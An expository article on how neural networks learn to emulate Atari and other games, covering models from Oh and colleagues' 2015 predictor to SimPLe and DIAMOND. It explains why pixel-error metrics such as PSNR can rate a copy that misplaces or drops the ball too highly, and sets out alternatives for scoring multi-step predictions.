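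*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) uses an artificial world called Rayworld, in which two discs move across a plane and the observer receives only 128 brightness values, one for each ray in a fan. The full state consists of eight numbers, the position and velocity of both discs, but nothing in the training forces a network to represent the state as those eight numbers. In one variant, a disc vanishes at random for 1 to 12 frames. Histories that differ only in where the disc was can then produce the same current observation, even though the disc will reappear in different places. To predict where it will reappear, the network has to carry the disc's position across the gap in some form.

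The histories a copy has to distinguish also depend on the player. Suppose a player starts in cell 1 and presses "reverse" once each time the ball arrives in cell 3. The ball never reaches cell 4, so a copy with no fourth cell would work for this player. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be compact when it only has to predict what one particular player will encounter, even if a model covering every possible action cannot be.

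### Copying an Atari at three levels

Copies of the Atari 2600 differ as much as the bouncing-ball machines do. The most literal kind simulates its transistors. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a group called Visual6502 made one from a 6502 processor, which Jonas and Kording treat as virtually identical to the Atari's 6507. The group dissolved the processor's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out from the images how its 3,510 transistors are connected. The simulation calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. It can run Atari games, but too slowly for anyone to play them for a reasonable length of time.

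A conventional emulator such as Stella reads the next instruction from the cartridge, decodes it, changes a register (one of the processor's small internal stores) or a byte of RAM, and repeats. When the game adds two numbers, the transistor simulation simulates all the switching in the processor's adding circuit, while the emulator performs one addition on the host computer. The emulator can leave out voltages, but it has to keep track of time, because an instruction that finishes too late for its line of the picture can put an object in the wrong place.

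Both of these copies still contain the cartridge's program and the values in the console's RAM. A neural predictor contains neither, and two predictors of the same game may have little in common. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) compares several. One, Simulus, converts each screen into a set of discrete codes and predicts the next codes one at a time. Another, STORM, predicts a compressed internal state with a fixed part and a random part.

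A neural predictor can still be equivalent to the original game. A copy of Entombed, for example, wouldn't have to run the game's pseudo-random number generator. But if earlier play determines which maze comes next, an equivalent copy has to retain whatever parts of that play affect the next maze.

A neural copy can lose information that the original game keeps. The company deepsense.ai, which worked with Google Brain on a neural simulation of Atari games, shows real Pong and its copy side by side in *Building a Matrix with reinforcement learning and artificial imagination*. At one point, the ball vanishes from the copy but not from the real game. If the copy has no other record of where the ball was heading, it has merged many histories that the original keeps apart, and it can recover the correct continuation only by luck.

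### Different mechanisms in trained networks

The bouncing-ball machines were designed to differ, but networks also arrive at different mechanisms through training alone. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines networks trained on the same kind of arithmetic as the ball's counter, adding numbers on a dial, so that with twelve positions, 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier researchers had found networks that represent each number as an angle and add the angles, as on a clock face. This paper found that other networks average two points on the circle and read the answer from where the midpoint falls. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention mechanism could switch it abruptly from one method to the other.

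How different these methods are depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a single network can contain both, but argues that the various solutions share a single, more abstract algorithm. People could disagree in the same way about the position-and-direction machine and the counter, which store different things but go through the same six distinguishable situations in the same order.

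Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks with identical outputs. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it over every pixel draws a picture. The output of each internal unit can also be drawn this way, which makes the whole computation visible. One network drew a skull and came from Picbreeder, a project that evolved networks without a fixed target image. Kumar and colleagues then trained another network by standard methods to draw the same skull. The evolved network had largely separate parts for separate features of the image, while the trained network split single features among several parts and tangled unrelated features together.

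A viewer could not tell the two networks' finished pictures apart. But when Kumar and colleagues varied individual connection strengths, the evolved network was much better at producing meaningful variations. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that networks with the evolved network's tidier organisation are also less likely to lose old abilities during further training. This would matter if an emulator's makers wanted to add a new level without damaging the old ones. These experiments used very small networks, and Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

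### Full access to the processor

If observations don't determine the mechanism, an obvious next step is to look inside. Jonas and Kording tested how much this reveals to an investigator who doesn't already know the answer. They applied the standard methods neuroscientists use on brains to the simulated processor, in which they could record and change everything. Engineers already understand the chip, so Jonas and Kording could check the results. A successful analysis would have led towards the textbook account, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers from the registers to an arithmetic unit built from adders, which are made from simple logic gates.

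Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games when disabled. These transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, and a game fails without one of them if it needs that operation. The researchers therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

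Other methods also found patterns that were of little help in explaining how the chip works. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six combined signals, some of the signals matched the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but they don't explain how the processor runs a program.

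The games in the study started up but nobody played them, so much of what the chip can do went unused, and Jonas and Kording themselves describe the analyses as naive. They suggest that the experiments with disabled transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. The mechanism may therefore still be understandable, but complete access and a perfect simulation were not enough to explain it, since the wiring diagram let them reproduce the chip's behaviour exactly before they had explained any of it.

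Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate two mistakes. One is to assume that a network uses any information an observer can read from it. In the third bouncing-ball machine, the extra bit records whether the player has pressed "reverse" an odd or even number of times, but clearing it changes nothing on the screen. The other is to assume that a part's importance reveals its job, as with the supposed Donkey Kong transistors. Networks are also harder to study because later parts sometimes compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one.

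Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation a part performs and then testing the predictions that follow. Suppose an investigator suspects that a number inside a copy of the bouncing-ball game is the six-step counter. Changing it from 1 to 5 should leave the ball in cell 2, but the next "go" should show cell 1 instead of cell 3. If this and similar predictions hold, the investigator has good evidence that the copy uses a counter. The original game may not use one, since a model's computations can differ from those that produced its training data.

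## How neural networks learn to emulate Atari games

The makers of a neural copy choose a layout for the network, a set of recordings of the game and a measure of error, but they don't write the copy's internal mechanism by hand. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error on those recordings. The measure of error matters a great deal in a game like Pong, where the ball covers only a handful of pixels. A network can reproduce almost the whole screen correctly and still leave out the ball, which is essential to the game.

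### The network of 2015

Oh and colleagues built an early network that successfully predicted Atari screens many steps ahead, given the player's actions. The network encodes the recent screens, combines the result with the action, and decodes the combination into a new screen.

The input is the last four frames in full colour, stacked so that each pixel has 12 numbers (three colour values from each of four frames). Four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the picture, turn this stack into progressively coarser maps of features. Because the filters cover all four frames at once, they can respond to movement, such as a car that is slightly further left in each frame. A final layer condenses the maps into a list of 2,048 numbers, hᵉⁿᶜ.

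The second stage brings in the action by multiplication:

hᵈᵉᶜᵢ = Σⱼ,ₗ Wᵢⱼₗ hᵉⁿᶜⱼ aₗ + bᵢ

Here a is a list with one entry per available action, set to 1 for the action the player chose and 0 for the others. The sum keeps only the weights that belong to the chosen action, so each action effectively has its own matrix for transforming the features. Because the layer multiplies the features by these weights, the effect of pressing "left" can depend on where the player's character is. If the layer instead added a term for each action, pressing "left" would change the features by the same amount whatever was on the screen.

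For a game with 18 actions, W would need about 75 million weights. Oh and colleagues replaced it with a product of smaller matrices:

hᵈᵉᶜ = Wᵈᵉᶜ (Wᵉⁿᶜhᵉⁿᶜ ⊙ Wᵃa) + b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. All actions now share the two large matrices, and only a list of 2,048 multipliers is specific to each action, which reduces the total to about 8.4 million weights. Sharing makes sense because much of what happens between two frames is the same whatever the player does. In the third stage, the network expands hᵈᵉᶜ into 128 small maps, then enlarges them into a colour picture of 210 × 160 pixels through four layers that roughly reverse the convolutions.

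The multipliers also show some of what the network learned. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, some multipliers varied strongly from one action to another. When Oh and colleagues kept only the roughly 40% that varied most, the network drew the submarine moving and left the rest of the picture blank. With only the remaining multipliers, the other objects moved and the submarine stayed where it was. The network had learned to separate the object the player controls from the rest of the game, without anyone labelling the submarine.

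They also built a recurrent version, which takes one frame at a time and updates a running summary of the frames so far. It reads 11 real frames before it starts to predict.

### Recordings and training

The recordings came from a game-playing program like the one Mnih and colleagues had developed, which chose 30% of its actions at random. For each of five games, Oh and colleagues collected about 500,000 frames for training and 50,000 for testing. They kept one in every four frames of play, so each training set covers roughly nine hours.

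Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and real pixels over K steps:

L_K(θ) = (1/2K) Σᵢ Σₜ Σₖ ‖x̂ₜ₊ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ − xₜ₊ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾‖²

In this formula, θ stands for the network's weights, i for the recording, t for the starting point and k for the number of steps ahead, from 1 to K. The real frame is x and the predicted one is x̂. When K is 1, every prediction starts from real frames. When K is larger, the network uses its own first prediction to make the second, so training penalises errors that make later predictions worse.

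Oh and colleagues trained the network in phases, with K equal to 1, then 3, then 5. The first phase ran for 1.5 million updates and the other two for a million each. They found that they needed this gradual approach, known as a curriculum, to keep the training stable. An untrained network produces useless frames, and it learns little from making further predictions based on them.

### Good videos with missing bullets

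The predictions stayed reasonable for 30 to 500 steps depending on the game, or about 2 to 33 seconds of play. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road, and the chicken reappears at the bottom when it reaches the top. Both versions of the network predicted this jump at step 257 of a rollout, and the recurrent one still tracked every object at step 500. In Ms. Pac-Man, both followed Pac-Man for 70 steps but lost track of the other characters, which move almost at random.

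A network with the same design but no action input could not predict what the player's character would do. Yet in every game except Seaquest, its squared error was not much higher than that of the network that received the actions. The character occupies so little of the screen that the error hardly depends on whether the emulator responds correctly to the controls.

The same weakness explains why the networks had trouble with the bullets in Space Invaders. A screen has 33,600 pixels. If a bullet covers ten of them, leaving it out affects 0.03% of the picture, so training does little to correct the omission.

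The networks also had trouble with objects that appear at random. New fish and divers enter Seaquest from either side, and the networks drew ones with plausible shapes and movements, but often not the ones in the recording. *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (Leibfried, Kushman and Hofmann, 2017) extended the network to predict the score as well as the screen, and found that the extended network underestimated the points a player would earn. A likely cause is that the recorded player aimed at objects in the real game, so the same shots missed if the network predicted those objects elsewhere.

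The network trained to predict both frames and rewards did best in Freeway, where its total predicted reward was still exactly right about 80% of the time after 51 steps. In Seaquest, it was right only about 40% of the time after 26 steps. Training on both tasks also encouraged the network to retain features that affect the score, which it might have discarded if trained on pixel error alone.

The version with a four-frame window missed the enemies' moves in Space Invaders and failed in Freeway at step 294, just as the chicken was restarting from the bottom lane. The game then ignores the player's actions for nine steps, and four frames are not enough to show how many of the nine have passed. The recurrent version handled both cases better but predicted positions less precisely. In one rollout it placed a character a pixel or two short of a crossroads. The real character turned upwards, but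 the predicted one was still in its corridor, so it could not turn and kept going right.

### Practice on its own predictions

Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, made two main changes to the recurrent design. One concerns where the action enters. If sₜ is the network's running summary at step t, and C(xₜ₋₁) is its encoding of the previous frame, then the two designs are

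- Oh and colleagues: sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, C(xₜ₋₁)) and x̂ₜ = D(sₜ, aₜ₋₁);
- Chiappa and colleagues: sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, C(xₜ₋₁)) and x̂ₜ = D(sₜ).

In the first design, the action reaches the summary only through its effect on the next picture, so a key press with a delayed effect and no visible trace would never reach the summary. In the second design, the action goes directly into the summary, and the network generates the picture from the summary alone.

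This also lets the network compute each state from only the previous state and action, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). It still starts from real frames, but afterwards it only has to draw a screen when someone wants to see one, which saves about 200 million arithmetic operations per step. Its long-term predictions tended to be worse, although it did better in some of the difficult games.

The second change is in training, where the previous frame can be either the network's own prediction or the real one from the recording. Chiappa and colleagues gave the network ten real frames and then had it predict the next 15. They trained versions in which 0%, 33%, 46%, 67% or 100% of those 15 steps used the network's own previous prediction. They used five million training frames per game, ten times as many as Oh and colleagues, and tested predictions up to 100 or 200 steps ahead.

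Training the network on more of its own predictions generally improved long-term accuracy, which was always best when the network used only its own predictions as input. This usually reduced accuracy over the first few steps, making the images less sharp. Chiappa and colleagues suggest that real frames shorten the period over which the network must predict accurately. If it receives a real frame before every prediction, it can use its capacity for fine detail and never has to predict an object's position accurately over many steps.

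A comparison of two training schemes supports this explanation. Both used the network's own predictions for 46% of the steps, but one placed those steps together at the end and the other alternated them with real frames. The alternating scheme gave worse long-term predictions because the network never had to predict more than two steps ahead.

The ten games responded differently:

| Game | Training with real frames only | Training with its own predictions only |
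|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Good, but the ball sometimes moves wrongly | Ball moves accurately |
| Pong | Good, but the ball sometimes moves wrongly | Ball and paddles move accurately |
| Freeway | Good, but the chicken sometimes disappears | Chicken hardly ever disappears |
| Fishing Derby | Poor over long rollouts | Good over long rollouts |
| Riverraid | No new objects or scenery | New objects and scenery, mostly in the right place |
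| Seaquest | Fish soon vanish and no new ones arrive | New fish often in the right place, but less sharp |
| Breakout | Ball and paddle consistently wrong | Ball missing |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Jumps to a new life after a few steps | Mixed training works better |
| Q*bert | Only the background after a few steps | Mixed training works better |
| Space Invaders | Poor over long rollouts | Mixed training works better |

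In Breakout, the scheme that lost the ball had about the same long-term pixel error as the mixed schemes, so someone choosing by that error alone could have picked an unplayable copy of the game.

Longer training sequences helped up to a point. Splitting 30 steps into two blocks of 15 let the network learn to continue Riverraid correctly after the player lost a jet. With 75 steps, some predictions of Fishing Derby faded, and in Pong the ball and the opponent's paddle could suddenly switch movement patterns. Training a network on its own predictions also ties it more closely to the recorded style of play, and people could play for longer on the copies produced by mixed training.

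### Three reasons for collapse in a Pokémon copy

*Game Emulation via Neural Network* (2022) describes a small hobby project in which the programmer Ollin Boer Bohan built a neural copy of the outdoor world of a Pokémon game that runs in a web browser. Bohan trained the network on videos that players had posted online. The videos did not include the players' key presses, so Bohan labelled each frame with a best guess of the keys pressed. The network received the previous frame and the current controls, and predicted the next frame.

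The first network had about 300,000 weights. Its predictions from real frames looked good, but when Bohan fed its output back in as input and tried to play, the picture turned into a mess of colour within a few hundred key presses. Bohan identified three possible causes.

The network might have been too small for any setting of its weights to reproduce the game well, so Bohan doubled its size to about 600,000 weights. The error fell, and the copy worked well at first but then collapsed again.

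The input might also leave out information that determines the next frame. In this case, it didn't include anything that had moved off the screen, and some of the guessed controls were inconsistent. Bohan corrected the labels and let the network make several guesses for each training example, counting only the best one. With these changes, the copy lasted longer but collapsed again.

The remaining cause was that the network had been trained only on real frames, never on its own output, so it had not learned how to handle a slightly wrong frame. Bohan began feeding earlier predictions back in during training, and occasionally replaced the input with random static or a black screen so that the network would learn to start a game from nothing. After that, the picture remained stable over long periods of play.

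Bohan argues that the first two problems should cause only imperfections, whereas the error on unfamiliar inputs has no limit. The order of the repairs fits this account but doesn't completely separate the causes, because Bohan kept the earlier repairs when adding the last one. Stability alone also didn't make the copy faithful. Automaton's *Scientist creates playable Pokémon overworld using a neural network* describes grass and ledges appearing and disappearing, and roads that vanish after the player has walked along them.

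### Choosing one future instead of blending several

When the input doesn't settle what happens next, squared error leads a network to blend the possibilities. Suppose a pixel will be white (1) with probability p and black (0) otherwise, and the network predicts a brightness v. The expected error is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v²

which is smallest when v = p. If a fish is equally likely to enter from the left or the right, the best prediction by this measure has a half-bright fish on each side. If there is a 5% chance of a bullet at some position, the best prediction there is a 5% trace of a bullet, which a viewer would probably not notice. Neither picture can occur in the game, and in a rollout the network then has to continue from it.

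A deterministic Atari game can cause this problem too if the network's memory is short. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) notes that a network with four frames of input may keep predicting the pause after a point in Pong because it can't tell when play should resume.

The SimPLe system deals with multiple possible next frames by adding a few bits (zeros and ones) to the network's input. During training, a second network receives the true next frame along with the past ones and produces bits that help the main network predict it. A fish on the left might correspond to one pattern of bits and a fish on the right to another, so the main network can learn to draw either fish at full brightness. When someone plays the copy, there is no true next frame, so a third network, which has learned which patterns of bits occur, generates the bits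 instead. Each pattern selects one future.

In the Pong pause, one pattern of bits could mean another paused frame, and a different pattern could mean the start of the next round. A copy that picks patterns at random would eventually leave the pause, but not necessarily when the real game would, because the bits let it pick a plausible future without restoring the missing information.

SimPLe also uses a modified loss. The network assigns probabilities to 256 possible values for each colour component of a pixel, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value. Kaiser and colleagues replaced this with max(loss, 0.03). Since −ln(0.97) is about 0.03, a pixel stops influencing training once the network is more than 97% confident of the right value. They found this crucial, and suggest that without the cutoff the network keeps improving its predictions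 of large areas of background, leaving less of the training for small things such as the ball. They also mixed the network's own predictions into its training input, increasing the share until it reached 100%.

SimPLe learned from about two hours of play per game. It predicted every pixel of Pong, Freeway and Breakout correctly for up to 50 steps at a time, though on screens reduced to half their width and height. It also made visible errors. The ball in Pong and Bowling sometimes split in two, and SimPLe's version of Kung Fu Master had a different number of opponents from the real game. Bullets tended to vanish in Atlantis and Battle Zone, and SimPLe struggled with Private Eye, where the whole scene changes at once.

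Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, took a different approach with DIAMOND, which generates each frame by diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, they add random noise to the real next frame. The network D receives the noisy frame x^τ, the noise level τ, the past frames and the actions, and has to recover the clean frame:

loss = average of ‖D(x^τₜ₊₁, τ, past frames, actions) − xₜ₊₁‖²

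To generate a new frame, DIAMOND starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps. The loss is still a squared error, so the network's first estimate, made from noise alone, is a blend of all the possible frames. DIAMOND moves only part of the way towards this blend. The partly cleaned picture resembles some possible frames more than others, so the next estimate gives those more weight, and after a few steps only one frame is left, determined by the random noise at the start.

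In Boxing, the network receives the player's commands, which control the white boxer, but the black boxer is hard to predict. With a single step, DIAMOND drew the white boxer correctly but blurred the black one across the places he might be. With several steps, it drew both boxers sharply. In Breakout, where the next frame is predictable, a single step was enough. Alonso and colleagues chose three steps for every game.

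Diffusion works with so few denoising steps only if the network is trained to predict the right target. An older version trains it to predict the noise instead of the clean picture. When the input is almost entirely noise, the network can do this well by copying its input, which teaches it little about the picture. With ten or fewer denoising steps per frame, that version's Breakout rollouts quickly drifted into nonsense. DIAMOND trains the network to predict the clean picture when the noise is strong, and its rollouts looked much more stable over 1,000 time steps.

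Alonso and colleagues also compared DIAMOND with IRIS, an earlier world model that predicts discrete codes, as Simulus does. In a sequence generated by IRIS, an enemy in Asterix became a reward, then an enemy, then a reward again. In IRIS's version of Breakout, the bricks and the score also changed inconsistently. DIAMOND avoided these faults in the sequences they examined, and correctly added seven points when the ball broke a red brick. Both models used screens of 64 × 64 pixels, about an eighth as many pixels as the original, so neither comparison covers details lost at that size.

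DIAMOND's memory is still a short stack of recent frames. Alonso and colleagues trained a version with 381 million weights, compared with about 4 million for Atari, on 87 hours of the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. It could run for hundreds of steps, but when a player walked up to a wall, the surroundings could drop out of its memory, and it might then generate a different area or weapon. It also let players jump again in mid-air, which the real game doesn't allow, because the recordings contained too few attempts for the network to learn that the second jump should do nothing. Bohan had listed both missing information and missing training examples as causes of errors, and both still caused errors in this far larger network.

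### Atari emulation in 2025 and 2026

A program written by hand can match an Atari emulator exactly. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) presents such a program, with calculations smooth enough for the methods used to train neural networks. In tests on 64 games, it matched an existing emulator in every byte of RAM for 30 frames and in every pixel for 60 frames. The smoothness can be adjusted, and at a setting slightly outside the exact range, Space Invaders was recognisable but missing a column of invaders. No learned emulator comes close to an exact match over long rollouts.

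In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) tested whether larger networks emulate games better. The design was deliberately simple: one network compresses each screen, and a transformer predicts the next compressed screen and the reward. When each game had its own model, trained on 100,000 recorded steps, greater size helped in some games and hurt in others. When Kim trained a single model on all 26 games, greater size improved results in every game once the model had passed a certain threshold. Recordings of other games can therefore help when a game has too few of its own to train a large network.

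However, a model trained on many games still can't copy a new game without further training. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* tested this outside Atari, with up to 20 games for training and five others for testing. Before training on the new games, no model predicted more than 3% of their frames exactly. After further training on 1,000 steps of human play, the models that had started with more games made fewer errors. Having more than two recordings of each game helped little.

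Diffusion has worked well for predicting Atari screens. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four designs and found that a diffusion model had the lowest prediction error on Atari, though another design was more precise on some simple physical systems. *JEDI* (2026) applies diffusion to a compressed version of the screen, which takes less computation than generating every pixel. In three games with a random frame skip of 2 to 6, agents trained with JEDI outscored those trained with DreamerV3, a widely used world model that doesn't use diffusion.

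General video generators, used unchanged, are no substitute for a model trained on the game. *From Observations to Events* (2026) compared several of them with a model trained on Atari to predict events as well as pictures. In Breakout, the Atari model correctly changed the score from 5 to 6, while the ball disappeared from a general generator's prediction. The general generators had not been trained on such small pictures, so the comparison is better evidence of how they perform unchanged than of what they could learn.

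Even specialised models fail in Pong, perhaps the simplest test. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* ran five of them for 512 steps, with the same outside program choosing the actions, and all five made obvious mistakes. In the examples shown, the ball disappeared in DreamerV3, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND. The ball bounced wrongly off the paddle in TWISTER and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus. STORM did not respond properly to the controls.

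The researchers then gave the ball extra weight in training by locating it in each recorded frame and adding a second error term, the average squared error over the ball's pixels alone. Because this is an average, the ball's small size no longer reduces its influence. The rollouts improved for DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER, although some errors remained. STORM did not clearly improve, since its predictions do not respond to the controls and a sharper ball does not fix that. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters.

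Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, looked for the steps that cause a neural emulator to get the score wrong. They started 60-step rollouts from real play, used the recorded actions, and had a separate program read the rewards from the predicted frames. They then replaced a few predicted frames with real ones and measured how much the error in total reward fell. Across 44 combinations of model and game, most of them using released versions of DIAMOND, IRIS and Simulus, replacing the frames around rewards and game endings removed a median of 70% of the error. Replacing the same number of random frames removed 17%, and replacing the frames with the largest pixel errors removed 15%. The frames around rewards and game endings typically had slightly lower pixel error than other frames.

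Liu and Tang also compared models trained on squared error with diffusion models trained on the same recordings. In Freeway, the reward was readable at the correct step for 9% of real scoring events with squared error and 94% with diffusion. The figure rose from 35% to 77% in Pong, from 7% to 23% in Breakout and from 6% to 36% in Seaquest. Allowing the squared-error models to be a few steps early or late recovered few of the missing events, so most of the missing events were not drawn readably at all. Diffusion did better even though the squared-error models had received more training.

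Diffusion still missed most of the scoring events in Breakout and Seaquest, and can also invent some. In Boxing, the released version of DIAMOND predicted an average total reward of 6.67, when the actual average was 2.31. Restoring the frames around real scoring events removed only 12% of that error, while restoring all the other frames removed 72%.

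## Running and scoring a multi-step prediction test

A multi-step prediction test starts the original game and the copy from the same moment of play, gives both the same actions, and compares what they show at several horizons. The tester chooses the starting points, the real frames to supply, the actions, and how to run and compare the two systems. A careless choice in any of these can make a poor copy look good.

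### The procedure

The starting points should come from games outside the copy's training data. Holding out whole games is safer than holding out random clips, because two clips from one game can share a score, a setting and much of the action. *Rocket Science*, General Intuition and Kyutai's collection of recordings of the car-football game Rocket League, sets aside 62 matches for testing.

Random starting points may still miss rare events. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. It uses short scripted scenarios, each starting in a state that reliably exercises one part of the game, from collecting wood to making an iron sword. A tester of Pong could likewise add starting points where the ball is about to reach a paddle.

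The copy then receives warm-up frames, which are real screens from which it can infer velocities and other hidden state. These frames don't count towards the score. Chiappa and colleagues supplied 10 frames, and Liu and Tang supplied 36. Some models accept only a fixed number. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compares several released robot-video models that take between one and nine frames, and gives each the number it was built for. Such a comparison measures the models' memory as well as their predictions.

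The actions usually come from the same held-out recording as the starting point. Chiappa and colleagues point out that this tests the copy only on the style of play in its training data, so they also had a person play the copy. After the warm-up, the copy receives the actions but no more real frames. The original game runs the same actions from the same state, but if it is deterministic, the recording already shows the result.

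Finally, the tester compares the model's predictions with the original game's output at several horizons, because a single average over all steps would not show when the errors appear. Chiappa and colleagues plotted the error at steps 5, 10 and 100, averaged over 10,000 sequences.

### Baselines

A score means little unless the tester knows what a useless copy would get. The simplest baseline repeats the last warm-up frame for the whole rollout. Most of a Pong screen never changes, so this baseline gets nearly every pixel right. *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026) also scores plainly wrong clips, including an all-black clip, one played backwards and one shifted by 100 pixels. A measure that gives the backwards clip a good score is little use for judging movement.

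Another baseline is a predictor that ignores the actions. Oh and colleagues trained a network without action input, and its squared error nearly matched their full network's in most games. Running the same copy with the wrong actions takes less compute. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends masked, shuffled and incorrect actions from the same starting states. Genie, a model that learns playable worlds from video, has a score of this type called ΔPSNR, which measures how much picture accuracy drops when random actions replace the right ones. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) cites ΔPSNR because ordinary measures of picture quality don't establish that a rollout follows its actions.

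If shuffling the actions leaves the score unchanged, the copy's predictions may not depend on the actions, or the measure may be too coarse to detect their effect. The tester can find out which by shuffling the actions in the original game and scoring the result against the game's unshuffled recording. If that score barely changes either, the measure is too coarse.

### Pixel error and the misplaced ball

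The most common measure is mean squared error, or MSE. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

where x is the real frame, x̂ is the predicted one and N is the number of values in a frame. Definitions vary. Chiappa and colleagues sum over the pixels instead of averaging, so their figures are 33,600 times larger for a full Atari screen.

Researchers often convert MSE to peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

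PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

Higher is better, and each extra 10 dB means a tenfold smaller error.

Suppose a Pong ball covers eight pixels, at full contrast with the background, on a screen of 210 × 160. If the copy draws everything else perfectly but puts the ball in the wrong place, eight pixels are bright that should be dark and eight are dark that should be bright. The MSE is 16/33,600, or about 0.0005, and the PSNR is about 33 dB. The same calculation gives scores for other mistakes:

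| What the copy draws | PSNR |
|---|---|
| The ball in the wrong place | 33.2 dB |
| No ball | 36.2 dB |
| A half-bright ball in each of two places, one of them correct | 39.2 dB |
| The ball in the right place, but every pixel off by 6 brightness steps out of 255 | 32.6 dB |

The only playable copy in this table has the lowest score. A copy that leaves the ball out scores higher than one that misplaces it, and one that draws two ghostly balls scores higher still. The frozen-frame baseline also gets 33.2 dB when only the ball has moved, by more than its own width. So a copy with a PSNR of 33 dB may have learned nothing about the ball.

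The score also depends on how the errors are averaged. Suppose a copy draws one sharp ball and picks the right place half the time. Averaging its squared errors and then converting to PSNR gives 36.2 dB, which is worse than the copy that draws two ghostly balls. But many researchers compute PSNR for each frame and average the results. A perfect frame would then have an infinite score, so *Inertial Video World Models* adds 10⁻⁸ to the MSE, which limits the score to 80 dB. The sharp copy now averages about 57 dB and beats the ghostly one. *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* uses a limit of 100 dB, which would raise the sharp copy's average to about 67 dB for the same pictures.

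### Perceptual distance

Perceptual measures compare the patterns in two pictures instead of their separate pixels. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It passes both pictures through a neural network already trained on images and compares the network's internal activity:

LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x)ₚ − φₗ(x̂)ₚ)‖²

Here φₗ(x)ₚ is the normalised activity at position p in layer l, HₗWₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and wₗ is a list of weights fitted to people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Lower scores are better. According to *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), LPIPS matches human judgment better than pixel measures do, and gives blurry pictures worse scores even when their MSE is low.

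The two kinds of measure can rank models in opposite orders. *Dexterous Tactile World Model* (2026) compares a model that uses vision and touch with one that uses vision alone. The vision-only model had higher PSNR on every set of test clips, and also higher SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. The model with touch had better LPIPS on every set. Squared error favours blended, faded pictures, so the model with more realistic contrast scored lower on PSNR and SSIM.

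LPIPS still doesn't identify the moments that matter in a game. In Liu and Tang's frame-replacement test, choosing frames by LPIPS error worked no better than choosing them by pixel error, and slightly worse than choosing at random. Choosing by SSIM did slightly worse than choosing by LPIPS. The steps with the highest LPIPS error were scoring events or game endings no more often than random steps were.

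### Scoring objects and game variables

One remedy is to score only the part of the picture that matters. *WorldOracle* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, computes PSNR only around the robot's arm and the objects it handles, because static background can dominate a whole-frame score. For the misplaced Pong ball, a 20 × 20 square containing both the real and the predicted position gives an MSE of 16/400 and a PSNR of 14 dB, compared with 33 dB for the full screen. The square has to cover both positions, because one around the real ball alone would miss a second ball the copy had drawn elsewhere.

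Instead of comparing pixels, a tester can locate the ball in the predicted and real frames and report the distance between the two positions. Once the two balls no longer overlap, PSNR is the same whether they are 5 pixels apart or 100, but the distance distinguishes a small error from a large one. Frames with no ball have no distance to average, so they need to be counted separately.

*StatePlay* (2026) scores predictions of a fighting game's variables, which are the timer, both players' health and both skill meters. It expresses each error as a fraction so that the errors can be averaged across variables. A difference of only a few pixels between two health bars can decide who wins.

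These scores depend on the program that reads the variables from the picture, so the tester has to check that program too. Liu and Tang trained a reward reader for each Atari game and used it only if it reached an F1 score of 0.90 on separate recordings. (F1 combines the rates of missed events and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) For DIAMOND in Freeway, replacing every predicted frame with a real one removed 86% of the measured error in total reward. The remaining 14% came from the measuring method, so even a perfect copy would have shown it. Timing was also a problem in Freeway because the score on the screen changes slightly after the step that earns the point.

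### Games with more than one possible future

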